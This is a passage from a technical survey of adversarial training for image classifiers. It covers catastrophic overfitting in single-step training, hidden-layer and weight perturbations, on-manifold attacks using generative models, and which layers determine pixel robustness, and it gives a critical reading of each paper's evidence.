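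This doesn't explain why FGSM alone isn't enough. FGSM already perturbs the pixels, and the sub-network that starts there contains every other sub-network, so if starting early were enough, FGSM training would be the most stable method. Park and Lee left the theory to future work. They also didn't test the blocks one at a time, so the useful perturbation could be in the first block, the second, or the combination.

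Perturbing early layers may work because it disturbs a shortcut before it forms. If a collapsed network recognizes the FGSM pattern in its first few layers, noise added in much later layers can't disrupt that recognition. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, found evidence for such a shortcut in an 18-layer network trained with random-start FGSM at 16/255. During the collapse, the loss became sharply sensitive to weight changes in the early layers first, and the largest singular values of those layers' weights nearly tripled, while the later layers changed much less.

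Lin and colleagues then removed the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network. Accuracy under FGSM fell by 22 points, while accuracy under PGD rose from about zero to 2.65%. Removing large weights from the last layers had less effect. The rise under PGD is tiny, but these opposite changes are what one would expect if those weights served mainly to defend against FGSM.

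Sinha and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results at a fairly deep layer, but they used PGD on the pixels, so they had no single-step collapse to prevent. The best depth for making a stable network more robust may differ from the best depth for preventing collapse.

### Perturbing weights instead of activations

Lin and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP). One backward pass gives perturbations for both the pixels and the weights, and training continues from the perturbed weights. All the images in a batch share the same weight perturbation, whereas SLAT gives each image its own hidden-layer perturbation. LAP also scales the perturbation with the size of the weights, so larger weights don't weaken its effect.

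The perturbation shrinks rapidly with depth. With the published settings and 18 layers, the second layer gets about 35% of the first layer's relative perturbation and the last gets less than 1%. Perturbing only the first layer failed to prevent the shortcut, and perturbing all layers equally greatly reduced clean accuracy. Similarly, in SLAT's depth test, the benefit came from perturbing early layers, while perturbing deep layers added overhead.

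Training with LAP took 7% longer than with FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding LAP raised FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 41.24%. N-FGSM, which starts from stronger random noise and doesn't collapse at this budget, improved from 44.21% to 44.97%. Ten-step PGD training reached 46.37%. At 32/255, N-FGSM collapsed without LAP and reached 8.85% with it. Lin and colleagues did not test SLAT, so they did not directly compare perturbing weights with perturbing activations.

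### Perturbing the class scores without a gradient

A few months before SLAT, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Speeding up Adversarial Training in Latent Spaces*, perturbed the class scores without computing an attack gradient. They used a simple formula for the smallest change to the scores that brings an image to the decision boundary. If the correct class has the highest score, the method replaces the top two scores with their average. For example, an image with scores of 5 for cat and 3 for dog gets 4 for both, and training continues from the tied scores.

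Some images are too far from the decision boundary for a small pixel change to fool the network. Qian and colleagues therefore applied the perturbation only when the gap between the top two scores was below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 they set the threshold to 3.63, the average gap among images on which FGSM could fool the network at a budget of 0.01.

Training for four epochs took 2.86 minutes, compared with 7.73 for random-start FGSM and 17.37 for seven-step PGD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the times were 4.25, 15.59 and 53.45 hours. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7 to 15 points higher than with the other forms of adversarial training.

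The evidence for robustness is poor. Qian and colleagues tested only with transferred adversarial examples, not white-box attacks. Even so, their method lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the budget grew, while the other adversarially trained networks barely changed. Their method did best on the ImageNet subset, but PGD training did worse than ordinary training on that subset, which suggests that the transferred examples were too weak to measure robustness.

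There is also little reason to expect the method to give much protection. Goodfellow and colleagues' objection to perturbing the last hidden layer applies even more strongly to the class scores, which have only the softmax above them. In effect, the method changes the loss for clean images near the boundary, and a network can avoid that change by scaling up its scores until the gaps between them exceed the threshold.

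### Pixel-only methods catch up

Most later work on fast training returned to perturbing pixels. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* that images with large input gradients are the most likely to trigger catastrophic overfitting. Their method, ATAS, uses smaller steps for these images and starts each attack from the perturbation found in the previous epoch.

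ATAS reached 48.72% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in 98 minutes. SLAT reached 44.62% on the same architecture, but the training setups differed. PGD training, for example, scored 51.27% in the ATAS experiments and 48.65% in Park and Lee's. ATAS was 2.6 points behind its own PGD baseline and SLAT was 4.0 points behind its own, so ATAS probably still has an advantage. Huang, Fan and colleagues describe SLAT but did not run it.

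*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead changes the norm used to define the step. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, which is a poor fit when a few pixels account for most of the gradient. The paper links this concentration to the onset of collapse. Its modified step reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using 1.42 times as much compute as FGSM. With the usual FGSM step, the same recipe collapsed in one of three runs.

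SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, uses gradients that training already computes to detect overfitting early. It compares the pixel gradient before the attack with the pixel gradient at the perturbed image, which is computed during the weight update. The two point in similar directions when the loss is nearly linear. In one FGSM run, their similarity began to fall around batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. SORA shortens its steps when the loss becomes more curved and varies their size from pixel to pixel, so the network can't overfit to one fixed step.

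Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods under the same conditions, with 100 epochs of training and a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets. SLAT is not among them. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
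| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |

NuAT penalizes differences between the class scores of clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information during training. Both came within half a point of the best PGD result in about 40% of the training time. FGSM's score is above zero because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a later collapse did not affect it. Averaging the weights raised the score of PGD training by 6 points, more than the gap between SLAT and PGD in Park and Lee's experiments.

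Pan later used the averaged weights to recover from collapse. After each epoch, the procedure checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images, and if it has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, training restarts from the averaged weights. The underlying method also penalizes differences between clean and perturbed class scores. Training collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the resets, but in none of the four with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took about half as long as PGD training.

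The reset works only if the averaged weights are still robust. It failed on plain FGSM training because they drifted along with the weights being trained. Pan applied the straight-line test only to training that perturbs the pixels, but it could also show whether SLAT's hidden perturbations make the training loss rise on the way to a collapsed network, which would help keep gradient descent from reaching one.

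## Adversarial training along the data manifold

The methods so far perturb a classifier's input pixels, activations or weights. Another family uses a separate generative model, whose decoder network turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. The attack changes the code slightly, the decoder produces a new image, and the classifier takes that image as input. If the decoder is good, the image is always plausible, whereas a perturbation of the classifier's own activations may correspond to no image at all. For example, the attack might produce a handwritten 8 with a shorter tail, where a pixel attack would produce an 8 covered in faint noise.

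The approach assumes that natural images of a class lie on or near a data manifold, a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. A 28×28 grayscale image has 784 pixel values, but most combinations of them look like static. Images of a handwritten 8 vary in only a few properties, such as slant, width and stroke thickness. A decoder that generates images from a ten-number code approximates this surface with a ten-dimensional one.

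### Mistakes on plausible images

A change to the code can also turn a 5 into a genuine 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" has made no mistake. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore built the true label into their definition. For an image x with label y, a changed image x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

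where p is the true distribution of images and labels. The classifier gets x̃ wrong even though y is still its most probable class.

To find such an image, an encoder first converts x into its code, z = enc(x). A gradient search then looks for the most damaging change ζ within a budget η:

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)

Nobody can compute p(y | x̃) for real images, so Stutz and colleagues enforced the label condition indirectly. They trained a separate generative model, a VAE-GAN, for each class, since a decoder trained only on fives should produce only fives. In a VAE-GAN, an encoder compresses each image into a code, a decoder rebuilds the image from that code, and a third network learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones. Training the decoder to fool the third network makes its images sharper.

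They also built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold is known exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. The typeface, the letter and six transformation parameters fully determine each image, and the transformation is differentiable, so the drawing procedure serves as a perfect decoder.

The main experiments used FONTS, EMNIST (a larger dataset related to MNIST) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 to control how well a small convolutional network generalized, and trained five networks for each training-set size. They attacked every network by changing the pixels, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and by changing the code, with η = 0.3. They measured robustness by the attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified test images that the attack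 caused the network to misclassify.

### Pixel attacks leave the manifold

For each adversarial image from the pixel attack on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest point on the manifold, which was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the full length of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. EMNIST has no exact manifold, so they approximated it around each image with the flat space spanned by the 50 nearest neighbors, and the result was the same.

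They explain this by the direction of the gradient. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero for nearly all natural images, so the loss hardly changes along the manifold. The gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so it must be perpendicular to the manifold. This can hold only close to an image, because the latent attack found points farther along the manifold where the loss was high.

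However, almost any perturbation would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. With the typeface and letter fixed, the FONTS manifold has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. On average, 6/784 of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold, so its distance from the manifold is about 99.6% of its length. For the 50-dimensional approximation on EMNIST, the figure is about 97%. The experiment shows that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but not that they leave it more than random noise would.

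The latent attack produced more meaningful changes. On FONTS, it rotated or stretched the letters. On the other datasets, it removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the pixels more.

### Latent attacks and test error

As the number of training images grew, both the test error and the success rate of the latent attack fell. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but less clear on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs were worse. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", because an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set.

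Equating on-manifold adversarial error with test error goes a little too far, although the two can move together. Test error measures how often a classifier fails on a random image, while an on-manifold attack looks for the worst image in a neighborhood. A classifier that fails on 1% of images could still have a failure close to nearly every image.

The connection suggests a training method. On-manifold adversarial training uses the usual min-max objective, with the maximum taken over changes to the code:

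min over θ of E [ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) ]

On FONTS, this reduced test error considerably, especially with few training images. A learned VAE-GAN worked about as well as the exact decoder. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of face photographs. Random changes to the code were not effective, so searching for the worst change mattered.

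Two further experiments show how the method depends on its generative model. In the first, Stutz and colleagues replaced the VAE-GANs with adversarially chosen shifts, shears, scalings and rotations of the training images, which are real variations in the data and need no learned model. This restored the benefit lost with poor decoders on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and it beat random transformations of the same kind. In the second, they trained one VAE-GAN on all classes together. Even with the latent budget cut to 0.1, some changes carried images across true class boundaries, and training on those images with their old labels gave slightly higher test error than ordinary training.

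On-manifold training did not make the networks more robust to pixel attacks. Those attacks move images almost entirely off the manifold, where this training does not constrain the network's predictions.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Stutz and colleagues used these results to dispute a claim in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). That paper constructs a classification task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

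In this task, the label y is +1 or −1. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%. Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is now a small number, so each feature is only slightly informative. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of these d features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who may move each feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, which makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

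A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot flip a feature whose value is 1 or −1. To do better than 95%, a classifier has to rely on the weak features, which the adversary controls. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a standard error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

For p = 95%, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data does not raise the limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

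Stutz and colleagues object that this adversary changes the true label. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. In the example above, they favor the other class by odds of about e¹⁸ to 1, while x₁ favors the original class by only 19 to 1. Under the full data distribution, the combined odds favor the other class by more than a million to one. Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, the attacked input is therefore not an adversarial example, and the classifier is right to change its answer.

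Under the definition used by Stutz and colleagues, an input can be an adversarial example only if the classifier disagrees with the most probable class. The most accurate possible classifier always chooses that class, so it has no adversarial examples, and accuracy and robustness cannot conflict at the optimum. Tsipras and colleagues instead keep the original label fixed within the perturbation budget, and they state that the most accurate classifier for their task is not robust in that sense. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their reply depends on their definition and that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

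Neither account fits ordinary photographs well. Tsipras and colleagues have good reason to keep the label fixed, because a change of 8/255 per pixel does not alter what a person sees. But that doesn't establish that photographs contain the weak, easily reversed features their theorem depends on. The other definition has a worse problem, because it needs p(y | x̃), which is undefined for images with zero probability. Stutz and colleagues say that pixel attacks produce such images, and they leave a more general definition to future work.

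The experimental results also conflict less than they appear to. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. In its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ distance of adversarial examples falls from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. Stutz and colleagues object that this compares different architectures and training methods. When they kept the model fixed and improved its accuracy with more data, pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before.

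That flat line is partly a ceiling effect, because the success rate for their fully connected networks stayed near 100% whatever the test error and had almost no room to rise. However, they found the same pattern on CelebA when they measured the average perturbation size, which has no such ceiling. Still, the finding concerns ordinary training, which leaves a network with little pixel robustness to lose.

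The two groups largely agree on what happens when someone switches from ordinary to adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improves clean accuracy when training images are scarce, most visibly on MNIST, and reduces it when they are plentiful. Stutz and colleagues found that it raised the test error on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST. On FONTS, it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. More data can therefore recover the lost accuracy on that dataset, but an ordinary network could use the additional data too. Combining pixel and latent perturbations let Stutz and colleagues choose how much pixel robustness to give up for better generalization.

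### Two manifolds' worth of attacks on natural images

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tried the method on photographs, which are harder to model than letters or clothes, while keeping the advantage of an exact manifold. They trained StyleGAN, a high-quality image generator, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. They then replaced every photograph with the closest image the generator could produce. The resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, lies exactly on the generator's manifold, though its images only approximate the originals.

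Their method, dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT), adds the two losses together. For each image with code w and decoder g, it minimizes

max over δ of L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max over λ of L(f(g(w + λ)), y)

The budget was 4/255 for the pixel change δ and 0.02 for the code change λ. The classifier was a ResNet-50. Both the latent and pixel attacks used 50 steps of PGD at test time.

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
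|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixel perturbation | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent, single-step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent, five-step | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both (DMAT) | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Latent training raised clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points and gave practically no protection against pixel attacks. This result is much clearer than a comparison of averages across small datasets because the manifold was exact, so a bad generator can't explain it. Pixel training did little against latent attacks. The ordinary network had 74.72% accuracy on clean images and almost no accuracy under latent attack, which shows that generalization and on-manifold robustness can differ widely.

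DMAT kept most of both benefits. Compared with pixel training, it gained 4.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 1 point of pixel robustness, or 2 points if an image counts as robust only when every pixel attack in the test fails.

Lin and colleagues also considered attacks that were not used in training. Some add adversarially chosen fog or snow, some bend the image, and others add wave-like Gabor patterns or exploit JPEG compression. The rest are pixel attacks that use a different norm.

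| Unseen attack | Pixel training | Latent training, five-step | DMAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Snow | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |
| Elastic | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% |
| Gabor | 50.43% | 5.19% | 51.61% |
| JPEG | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% |
| ℓ2 | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |
| ℓ1 | 21.21% | 14.67% | 29.68% |

DMAT did better than either method alone on every attack. The largest gain, 12 points, was on fog, which changes color and contrast over the whole picture, much as a change to the latent code might. The ℓ2 result is harder to explain, because latent training alone had only 5.92% accuracy on that attack, yet adding it to pixel training raised accuracy by 9.4 points.

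DMAT's advantage over pixel training may come from training on two adversarial versions of every image instead of one. Lin and colleagues ran no control with a second pixel attack or with random changes to the latent code, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using the manifold from the effect of extra, more varied training. They also measured robustness with PGD and similar attacks, not AutoAttack.

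The pattern mostly held on the original photographs, which do not lie on the generator's manifold. Clean accuracy was 74.72% for DMAT, 71.08% for pixel training and 67.21% for ordinary training, and accuracy under fog was 13 points higher than with pixel training. Pixel robustness was 2.7 points lower. (The ℓ1 figures for all four adversarially trained networks match those on OM-ImageNet to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

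When Lin and colleagues used TRADES for both kinds of perturbation, the losses in accuracy were larger. Adding the latent perturbation improved accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 46.36% to 55.09% and under fog from 18.14% to 30.64%. But accuracy under the standard pixel attack fell from 46.06% to 42.57%, and results on snow and Gabor patterns dropped by about a point.

### Searching for pairs of images

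*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas et al., 2017) had earlier tried to get pixel robustness from the manifold more directly. Its attack does not have to start from a training image. It searches for any two codes, z and z′, whose decoded images G(z) and G(z′) are close together but get very different outputs from the classifier. The paper calls this the overpowered attack because the attacker chooses both images.

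Jalal and colleagues first used their attack against Defense-GAN, the one defense that Athalye and colleagues had broken only partially. Defense-GAN tries to remove adversarial noise by replacing each input with the nearest image that a generator can produce and classifying the replacement. Athalye and colleagues had reduced its accuracy on MNIST from a claimed 96% to 55%. Jalal and colleagues adapted their attack to start from real test images and search the generator's codes for nearby images that the classifier mislabeled. The replacement step doesn't remove these changes, because the generator can reproduce the changed images. The attack also averaged over random noise to allow for small errors in that step. It reduced accuracy to 3% under the same perturbation budget.

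For training, they argued that a classifier that treats both members of every such pair alike is also safe on real images. Suppose every real image is within a distance a of an image the generator can produce, and the attacker moves a real image x by at most ε to x′. Let G(z) and G(z′) be the generated images closest to x and x′.

1. G(z) is within a of x.
2. x′ is within ε of x, so it is within a + ε of G(z). Its own closest generated image, G(z′), must be at least as near.
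3. Going from G(z) to x to x′ to G(z′) covers at most a + ε + (a + ε), so the two generated images are at most 2a + 2ε apart.

A defense that handles every pair within 2a + 2ε therefore covers the pair G(z) and G(z′). That is enough for a system like Defense-GAN, which classifies only generated images. But an ordinary classifier takes x′ itself as input, and the argument doesn't guarantee that it gives x′ and G(z′) the same class, because the triangle inequality limits only the distances between images. Pixel attacks move images off the manifold, where the classifier's outputs for x′ and G(z′) can differ completely, as they did for the latent-trained networks on OM-ImageNet.

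Jalal and colleagues combined PGD training with training on overpowered pairs. They started with a PGD-trained MNIST network, then alternated between a single gradient step on 50 overpowered pairs and five epochs of PGD training, repeating this cycle about ten times. The table gives accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, after training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

| Attack budget | PGD training | TRADES | Robust manifold defense |
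|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| 2.5 | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

The second row is suspicious because enlarging the attack budget by two-thirds lowered this network's accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 14 and 23 points for the other networks. Athalye and colleagues listed this pattern, in which a bigger budget brings few more successful attacks, as one of the symptoms of gradient masking. The MNIST comparison includes only PGD, with no transfer attack or other gradient-free test that could rule masking out.

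It is also odd that ten small steps on 50 pairs each make so much difference. Jalal and colleagues think the steps push the network out of a poor local minimum, so that PGD training can then find a better one. If so, a random push might work as well, but they did not try one. Using the pairs more often could make the classifier overfit to flaws in the generated images and end up guessing at random. They say the method's main limitation is that it needs a good generator. Later work still built on the formulation. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), which uses generative networks to model natural variation in images, calls it foundational to its approach.

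### Returning hidden states to familiar territory

Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, looked for a manifold inside the classifier. They reasoned that hidden activations have a simpler structure than pixels, so a small model can learn which activations are normal. Instead of perturbing the activations adversarially, they inserted a denoising autoencoder between layers. This is a small network that receives a noisy vector and learns to output the clean one. At layer k it replaces the activations h with

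D(E(h + n))

where n is random noise, E is the encoder and D the decoder. Training adds two penalties to the usual losses on clean and adversarial images. One is the error in reconstructing h from a clean image. The other starts from the activations of a pixel-attacked image and measures how far the output is from the activations of the clean original. The second penalty trains the autoencoder to undo the effect of the attack.

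The gains over ordinary adversarial training were small:

| Test | Adversarial training | Fortified network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, 0.3 | 96.36% | 97.97% |
| MNIST, PGD, 0.1 | 96.98% | 98.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD, 0.1 | 77.90% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 0.03 | 79.34% | 81.80% |

On CIFAR-10, an autoencoder on the pixels reached 79.77%, so placing it in the hidden layers helped. But in the first row's test, Lamb and colleagues found that standard adversarial training reached 99.2% when they switched every layer from ReLU to leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of negative inputs through. This switch helped more than fortifying the network did.

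The ablations also cast doubt on the manifold explanation. Without the second penalty, accuracy in the first test was 96.46%, about the same as without an autoencoder. The benefit therefore came from learning to undo a known attack rather than from learning what normal activations look like. In a transfer test on MNIST, the full method raised accuracy from 93.83% to 97.82%, but adding the same layers without either penalty raised it to 96.98%.

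Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking on Fashion-MNIST by letting PGD change pixels without limit, and accuracy fell to zero, as it should without masking. On CIFAR-10 they reported accuracy only against FGSM. One network trained with FGSM scored 79.34% at a budget of 0.03, and another scored 79.57% at 0.3. A budget of 0.3 lets an attacker move every pixel by 77 of 255 brightness levels, so these networks had probably undergone catastrophic overfitting, a problem not yet named at the time.

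A follow-up, *State-Reification Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2019), extended the idea to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step and can drift further each time from the hidden states seen in training. Moving the hidden state back toward them improved accuracy on small tasks such as deciding whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones.

### Decoding the classifier's own features

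*LADDER*, by Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022), falls between perturbing a classifier's layers and perturbing a generative model. It perturbs the features that enter the classifier's last layer and uses a separately trained generator to turn them back into images. It then retrains the classifier on these images together with the clean ones.

Zhou and colleagues use a linear classifier, rather than the gradient of the loss, to choose the direction of the change. They fit a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, to the features of 400 images. They then move each image's features straight toward the classifier's boundary, with learned weights that favor some features over others. A longer step moves the decoded image closer to the other class.

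This raises the label problem again, because the generator covers all classes. In one series of images, a clear 2 gradually became a 3, and people could hardly tell which it was at intermediate step sizes. Zhou and colleagues consider such ambiguous images useful for training near the decision boundary. Stutz and colleagues' experience with a single VAE-GAN for all classes suggests that these images can also do harm when they keep the old label.

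Zhou and colleagues concentrate on attackers who cannot see the model, but they also report white-box tests on MNIST:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.13% | 1.80% | 0.69% |
| LADDER | 99.12% | 19.6% | 9.02% |
| FGSM on pixels | 92.31% | Not reported | 76.28% |
| PGD on pixels | 90.79% | 81.00% | Not reported |

LADDER did not reduce clean accuracy, but it improved pixel robustness very little. The comparison exaggerates how much pixel training reduces clean accuracy, since the PGD-trained network in the study by Sinha and colleagues had 98.4% clean accuracy on the same dataset. Zhou and colleagues retrained on 4,500 adversarial digits, whereas standard PGD training makes new ones for every batch.

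The ranking reverses against attacks that use LADDER's own decoded images. LADDER training raised accuracy from 69.78% to 98.23%, while accuracy with PGD training was 67.65%. As on OM-ImageNet, each kind of training protects against the kind of change used in that training.

For attacks without access to the model, Zhou and colleagues ranked every method on clean accuracy and on each attack, then averaged the ranks. LADDER came first on SVHN with an average rank of 3.71, but the undefended network scored 4.00 and beat several adversarially trained ones, so the ranking is weak evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10, LADDER had 47.75% accuracy on transferred AutoAttack examples, compared with 42.31% for the undefended network and 77.55% for a network trained on another pixel attack. Zhou and colleagues conclude that generator-based methods struggle on harder datasets. On MNIST, moving the features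 in a random direction gave the same average rank as moving them toward the decision boundary.

### Diffusion models as decoders

All this work was limited mainly by the quality of the generative model, and diffusion models have largely removed that limit. They turn random noise into an image through many small denoising steps, and the starting noise can serve as the latent code.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) applies on-manifold training to detectors of AI-generated images. It searches for starting noise from which a diffusion model produces images that fool a detector, then trains the detector on those images. The detector's average score on generalization tests rose from 79.19 to 94.63. Training on FGSM, PGD and other pixel attacks helped much less. Stutz and colleagues also found that on-manifold training improved performance on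 unmodified images in FONTS, but this paper uses a far stronger generator and a practical task. These results don't show whether the method improves robustness to pixel attacks.

Other papers use the same kind of search only for attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the code of a pretrained diffusion autoencoder to make adversarial images that also fool other classifiers. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) looks for realistic driving scenes that degrade the maps a self-driving car builds from its cameras. It keeps the road layout fixed and varies features such as shadows and surface texture. Someone could train on such scenes, as Stutz and colleagues did with rotated letters.

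Diffusion models can also improve robustness to pixel perturbations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses one to generate additional training images and also trains the classifier's internal representations to match the diffusion model's. Together, these two changes improved robustness under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The adversarial perturbations in this method are still changes to the pixels.

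## Whether protecting hidden layers stops pixel attacks

Hidden-layer training has a mixed record against pixel attacks. The two hidden-layer methods that still looked useful under AutoAttack, Sinha and colleagues' fine-tuning and Park and Lee's SLAT, also trained on perturbed pixels. Hidden perturbations may therefore help only if the early layers also learn to handle altered pixels. Retraining one part of a network at a time tests this fairly directly.

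### Early layers and pixel robustness

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six consecutive modules. They started with a fully trained network, chose a cut-off point, and reset all the weights on one side of it. They then retrained that side while keeping the other side frozen. If the original training had used clean images, the retraining used PGD images, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10 the outcomes were:

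| Original training | Retrained part | Retraining images | Robust afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Early modules | PGD | Yes |
| Clean images | Late modules | PGD | No |
| PGD images | Early modules | Clean | No |
| PGD images | Late modules | Clean | Yes |

A network was robust only if its early layers had learned from adversarial images. Retraining just the first two modules on clean images removed the robustness of a PGD-trained network and barely changed its clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut-off one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and the gains leveled off after the seventh. They also tried every combination of modules, and the early ones remained essential.

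The pattern is weaker on larger images. Later modules mattered more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the middle modules of a ResNet-50 mattered a great deal on ImageNet. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness, but on ImageNet the first modules alone were not sufficient. They tested with 200 steps of PGD instead of AutoAttack, so the absolute accuracies are probably too high, though this matters less for comparing layers.

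Later layers may be unable to correct the changes that a pixel attack causes in earlier ones. Suppose the early layers turn a cat image into an activation of 1 and a dog image into an activation of −1, and a permitted pixel change can move either activation by up to 3. The cat image can then produce any activation from −2 to 4, and the dog image any activation from −4 to 2. An activation of 0 could come from either image, so no later layer can classify both correctly, however it is trained. If better early layers limit the movement to 0.5, the cat image stays at 0.5 or above and the dog image at −0.5 or below, so a later layer trained only on clean images can tell them apart.

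Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted activations from clean and attacked images in two dimensions. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the two sets already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Pixel attacks therefore produced activations unlike those of clean images, rather than giving a cat the activations of a typical dog. Later layers might have learned to classify these unusual activations correctly, but the failure of late retraining suggests that they can't do so reliably.

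In adversarially trained networks, the activations from clean and attacked images overlapped closely. The attacks that still succeed probably turn one class's normal features into another's. These adversarial examples may look normal at every layer, which could weaken defenses that look for abnormal activations or push activations back toward normal ones, as Lamb and colleagues' fortified networks do.

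### What this implies for late perturbations

Siddiqui and Breuel perturbed only pixels, so any conclusion about hidden-layer perturbations is an inference. In the cat and dog example, the hidden-layer budget would have to be at least 3 to cover every pixel attack. The two clean activations are only 2 apart, so the later layers can't be correct for every perturbation within that budget.

The retraining experiments kept the early layers fixed, but hidden-layer training normally updates them too, so they could move cats and dogs further apart. However, if only a late layer is perturbed, the early layers process only clean images, and the training loss doesn't measure how they respond to altered pixels. They could separate the classes just by scaling up all the activations, which would protect against hidden perturbations of a fixed size but leave the network as easy to fool through its pixels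 as before.

This would explain several earlier results. Huang and colleagues perturbed only late layers on CIFAR-10 and saw small pixel changes grow into large hidden ones. In Park and Lee's depth test, perturbing the last two blocks did not stop single-step pixel training from collapsing. Sinha and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result at a fairly deep layer, but they started from a PGD-trained network and kept a pixel loss, so their early layers were already trained against pixel attacks.

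### Feature scattering

Another approach perturbs the pixels and uses the network's features only to choose the perturbation. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) perturbed a whole batch of images together to move their features as far as possible from those of the original batch. These features are the network's outputs just before the softmax, so they are class scores rather than activations from the middle of the network.

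To measure the distance between a clean batch x₁, …, xₙ and a perturbed batch x′₁, …, x′ₙ, Zhang and Wang used optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another:

D = min over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · [1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(x′ⱼ))]

Tᵢⱼ is the share of clean image i that the plan assigns to perturbed image j. These shares must sum to 1/n for each clean image and for each perturbed image. The cost in brackets is 0 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

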